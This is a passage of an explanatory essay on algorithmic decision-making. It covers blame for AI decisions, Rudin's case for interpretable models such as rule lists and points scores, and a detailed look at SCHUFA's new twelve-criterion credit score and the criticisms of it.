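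*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested part of the argument in three studies with 1,153 people in total. In the first, 209 participants read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI had rejected. The AI either gave no explanation, cited her lack of experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company using it deserved.

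Citing a lack of experience did not change any of these ratings, which counts against the idea that an AI attracts blame merely by giving reasons. When the AI cited her sex, participants blamed the developer and the company more, but their blame of the AI did not increase. In a second study, 406 people read about a hospital AI that had classed a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. Again, an ordinary explanation did not change blame compared with no explanation, and a discriminatory one increased blame on the developer.

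So people do blame the humans in charge when they learn that a decision had an improper ground. But as the paper notes, an employer is unlikely to admit to one so openly, and common explanation methods may not reveal it either.

The researchers didn't ask how much blame Taylor deserved, so they didn't test whether explanations shift blame to decision subjects. A direct test would be to show people the refusal in row 3 with either the counterfactual about debt or the one about income, and ask how much the applicant was to blame.

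## Using an interpretable model instead

A lender whose model has a short, readable rule can publish that rule, so it doesn't have to choose among explanations. Rudin proposes a mandate that nobody deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She suggests treating the sale of such a black box as a form of false advertising.

She concedes that a very broad mandate could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would help. A company that charges for each prediction would also lose its income once customers could work out the predictions by hand, so she suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

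Both proposals depend on how hard somebody looks for an interpretable model. A company that would rather sell its black box has little reason to look hard, and a failed search doesn't prove that no such model exists. A regulator could let outsiders search for one using the same data.

Some models are black boxes only because a company keeps them secret. According to Rudin, COMPAS's documentation indicates that people could interpret the model if its owner disclosed it. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the legal scholar Cofone argues that those who choose secrecy often benefit from it. His example is nH Predict, a tool that US insurer UnitedHealth used to decide how long elderly patients should receive care after a hospital stay. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Publishing those two figures would have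 alerted people to the problem without disclosing the model, though patients would still not have learned why the tool had cut their care short.

### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a case determines the output. Rudin gives one that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida data. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

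1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On these data, the list and COMPAS make both kinds of error at similar rates. Anyone can see that among 18-year-olds with no record, the list predicts an arrest for men but not for women, and a defence lawyer could object to that in court.

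CORELS searches for the list with the lowest total of

share of cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

Suppose that the lender's past borrowers repaid in exactly the pattern of its table, so that those in the four approved rows repaid and the others defaulted. With λ = 0.1, three candidate lists have these totals:

| List | Share wrong | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everybody | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
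| Approve if debt is low; otherwise refuse | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Refuse if income is steady and debt is high; otherwise refuse if there is neither income nor guarantor; otherwise approve | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The algorithm chooses the list with two rules. If λ were 0.3, the totals would be 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, and it would choose the list that refuses everybody. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

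CART missed the lender's short rule because it chose one question at a time. CORELS compares whole lists, and *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) explains how it avoids trying them all. For each possible opening of a list, it calculates a total that no list with that opening could beat. If that total is no better than the best found so far, it discards every list that begins that way. In the example, once it has found a total of 0.2, it can skip all lists with three or more rules, because their penalty alone is at least 0.3. On the Florida data, the search took less than a minute.

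Aïvodji and colleagues add a limit on how differently the list may treat two groups. Earlier interpretable methods had treated groups less equally than black boxes did. On a standard income data set, one interpretable method left a gap of about 5 percentage points between the groups' rates of favourable predictions, while a black box left about 2.5. Both were about 80% accurate, so a mandate that compared only accuracy would not have revealed this difference. Aïvodji and colleagues report that their lists are competitive with black boxes.

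### Points scores and additive models

Doctors have devised hundreds of points scores by hand. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin helped develop, learns them from data. It gives each input a whole number of points between −10 and 10, searching for the combination that minimizes prediction error plus a penalty for each input used. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model to whole numbers instead tends to make it less accurate.

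One of its scores estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release. It gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It deducts a point for being 40 or older. The published risks fit the formula

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 45-year-old with a long arrest record that includes a local ordinance violation gets 3 points for the record and loses 1 for age, which leaves 2 points and a risk of 73%. A 22-year-old with the same record has 4 points and a risk of 95%. A 22-year-old with no prior arrests has 1 point and a risk of 50%.

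A short list also shows a judge what the score leaves out. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to allow for it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

An additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(length of employment) + …

In an additive model, people can study each input's curve separately, since its contribution doesn't depend on the other inputs. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as the black boxes on these data.

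No additive model can reproduce the lender's table, for the same reason that no points system can. A developer who tried only points systems might conclude that accuracy required a black box, even though a list of two rules would reproduce the table exactly.

### Many models for the same data

Rudin expects accurate interpretable models to exist for many tasks because data are finite and often allow many different models to predict almost equally well. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models.

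Limited test data make it hard to tell these models apart. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of an accuracy of 80% is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

so a difference of one point between two models could easily be due to chance.

A simple model can also be accurate overall because unusual cases are rare. Its errors may then all fall on a minority, as the debt rule's do. A mandate based only on overall accuracy could make a lender replace a model that was right about everybody with one that was wrong about that minority. The mandate would therefore also have to require equal performance for each group.

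The argument is weaker when data are plentiful and the outcome depends on an intricate pattern, because fewer simple models then perform nearly as well as the best model. Rudin presents it as a reason to expect that interpretable models exist, not as proof.

Rudin welcomes a large Rashomon set because experts can pick a model they understand, but it also creates a problem for the lender. If one model refuses an applicant whom an equally accurate one would approve, the lender can't justify the refusal by citing accuracy. It needs another reason for choosing that model.

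### Evidence on accuracy

Rudin's claim is mainly about tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or debt. Besides the FICO competition, she cites her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpretability improved accuracy more, because her team could interpret the results, find errors in the data and try again. The most accurate models the team found were short.

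Experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys, so matching it shows that a short list of rules can replace a widely used product, but not that such a list can match the best available black box. Rudin also cites studies in which interpretable methods predicted re-arrest about as well as standard machine learning.

All this evidence dates from 2018 or earlier, before tabular foundation models such as those that Biloš and colleagues examined, so it can't establish that a points score would match the accuracy of these models today. The comparison may also differ between a lender with five well-chosen columns and a hospital with thousands of raw measurements. Rudin's weaker proposal would help here by requiring each organisation to publish the accuracy of both interpretable and black box models on its own task.

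Even then, someone would have to decide what to do when the interpretable model is slightly less accurate. With 100,000 applicants, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions. The mandate covers only interpretable models that perform equally well, so it doesn't settle whether a readable rule is worth those extra errors.

### Images, text and speech

Rudin accepts that deep learning greatly improved performance on images, and that a short rule about pixels makes no sense. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a slight movement of the camera can change nearly all of them without changing what the picture shows. A rule about the brightness of one pixel would therefore be useless, even though it would be easy to read. Text and speech raise similar difficulties, since people can express the same fact in many ways and a single sound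 sample means nothing on its own.

She therefore proposes a different standard for images, based on how experts explain a classification to each other. A birdwatcher might point to the throat and say that it looks like a sparrow's. Chen, Li and colleagues built networks that work in a similar way. During training, the network selects parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head of a blue jay. It then compares parts of a new image with these prototypes:

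evidence for a species = sum of (similarity to each of its prototypes × that prototype's weight)

The comparisons are part of the calculation that produces the output, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues derived them from.

However, the network also learns what counts as similar, in layers that nobody can read. A user can see that it matched one throat with another but not whether the match was based on colour, shape or lighting. The weighted vote among past borrowers had the same limitation. Prototypes could still reveal crude faults. Rudin mentions a network for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which describes the equipment rather than the patient. A prototype showing that word would have exposed the problem, though she grants that a post-hoc explanation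 would have too.

Critics can therefore reply that, for such data, there may be no readable rule over the raw inputs. One compromise, which Leonelli suggests for benefit applications, is to have a network extract named findings from the image or document and then apply a readable rule to those findings alone. Applicants could check whether the network had read their income correctly from a payslip, but patients would find it much harder to check a finding on an X-ray.

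### SCHUFA's switch to points

Credit scoring uses tabular data, so it is a favourable case for Rudin's proposal. According to a client alert on Mondaq, SCHUFA, the bureau in the German judgments, replaced a method that used about 250 data attributes with a points score based on twelve criteria on 17 March 2026. Consumers had previously seen a different score from the ones companies used, but SCHUFA states that both now see the same one. The trade association BIIA reports that the bureau had postponed the launch until enough companies had switched, since a published formula doesn't help people whose bank still uses a different one.

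BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* lists the twelve criteria. The ranges below come from SCHUFA's pages, except the three marked with an asterisk, which come from the website Expatica.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 |
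| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months* | 0–66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan* | 0–61 |
| Property loan or guarantee for one | 0–55 |
| Identity check | 0–38 |
| Age of newest credit line* | 0–36 |
| Status of instalment loans | 0–19 |

The lowest values add up to 100 and the highest to 999, the two ends of the scale.

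Suppose someone has lived at the same address for ten years and has had no inquiries about accounts or cards in the past year. They then move house and open a new current account. SCHUFA gives 63 points for ten years at an address and none for the first seven months, and SCHUFA gives 117 points for no account inquiries and 82 for one:

(63 − 0) + (117 − 82) = 98 points lost

They can work this out without looking at the other ten criteria, because the score is additive. They also don't need a reference population, which a lender must choose when using SHAP. If SCHUFA's figure differs from the sum of the published points, there is an error in the data or the software.

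### What a refused applicant can do with the points

An applicant can look for errors and see how much they affect the score. A wrong date for a house move could lower it by up to 94 points. Getting the date corrected may be harder. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), collects complaints that reached German consumer advice centres between March and May. One person reported that SCHUFA would correct the age of their address only if they paid for an official certificate of residence, and that it didn't disclose where the wrong date had come from. vzbv warns that these cases don't show how common such problems are.

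Applicants can also plan ahead. After someone settles a default, SCHUFA gives them 100 points for that criterion, then 135 after one year and 152 after two, and it stores the default for three years. Someone without a credit card can find out how many points they would lose by getting one. SCHUFA gives 24 points for having no card, because there is no credit risk, but none for a card less than six months old. They would lose another 35 points for one inquiry, making a total loss of 59 on these two criteria. Vaassen's student lacked this kind of advance information, which applicants can get here without first being refused.

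The list also shows what SCHUFA doesn't count. One man told his advice centre that he had more than €300,000 in cash and no debts, yet his score was only 695. None of the twelve criteria measures savings or income, so the score doesn't reflect his wealth. He can point this out to a bank, which can then consider his savings without counting them twice.

SCHUFA calculates no score for people while they have an unpaid default, and instead informs companies of the default. It also gives no score to minors or to people about whom it has too little data.

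The points also don't show how a bank reaches its decision. Banks combine the score with other data, and a bank could feed a fully transparent score into its own black box. vzbv asks lawmakers how consumers are supposed to find out what effect scoring has on whether they get a loan or a phone contract.

Several people complained that their rating had dropped although nothing in their finances had changed, and that SCHUFA answered their questions with general remarks. Publishing the new points can't fully explain such a drop, because people would also need the old rule to see what caused it.

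### Criteria and weights that still need reasons

People who know all the points may still ask why a criterion counts. "What does my home have to do with my finances?" one consumer asked. On its page about the address criterion, SCHUFA says that people who have moved recently are statistically more likely to have payment difficulties, but it gives no figures. Without them, a reader can't judge whether the difference in risk justifies 94 points, compared with 55 for a property loan. Even if the correlation is strong, it might still be unfair to count a move against someone who moved for a better job. Selbst and Barocas's point about rules without a visible justification applies here too.

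Consumers don't control all the criteria. SCHUFA gives 99 points to people with at most one inquiry from outside banking and none to those with four or more. Online shops and phone companies decide whether to inquire, so someone who pays every bill on time can lose points because of their inquiries. SCHUFA counts inquiries within 28 days only once, which reduces the problem for people who shop within a short period.

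The weights also reflect choices. SCHUFA says it reduced the weight of inquiries from 40% in its previous score for banks to about 20% in the new one because online shopping has grown. That may be a good reason, but the change helps people with many inquiries relative to those with few. To evaluate the change, an outsider would need to know how often people in each group default.

Age isn't one of the criteria, but several of them depend on it. A 22-year-old who signed a first bank contract at 18 gets 23 of the 69 points that SCHUFA awards for the oldest contract, and can't get more by behaving better. One 22-year-old complained about this kind of disadvantage. An auditor would have had to run tests to detect it under the old method, but anyone can now find it by reading the table. SCHUFA still has to show that young people's short histories predict defaults well enough to justify the deduction.

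The table of points doesn't show how well the score predicts defaults, or whether it predicts them better or worse than the old score did. The reform therefore shows that a large credit bureau can work with a readable rule, but not that the rule is as accurate as a complex model. vzbv asks how anyone can ensure that the data and models are valid.

It also calls for a procedure for hardship cases. An additive score deducts the same 63 points whether someone leaves a home of ten years to care for a parent or to avoid creditors. To treat these cases differently, SCHUFA or the bank would need to have a person consider the reasons for the move.
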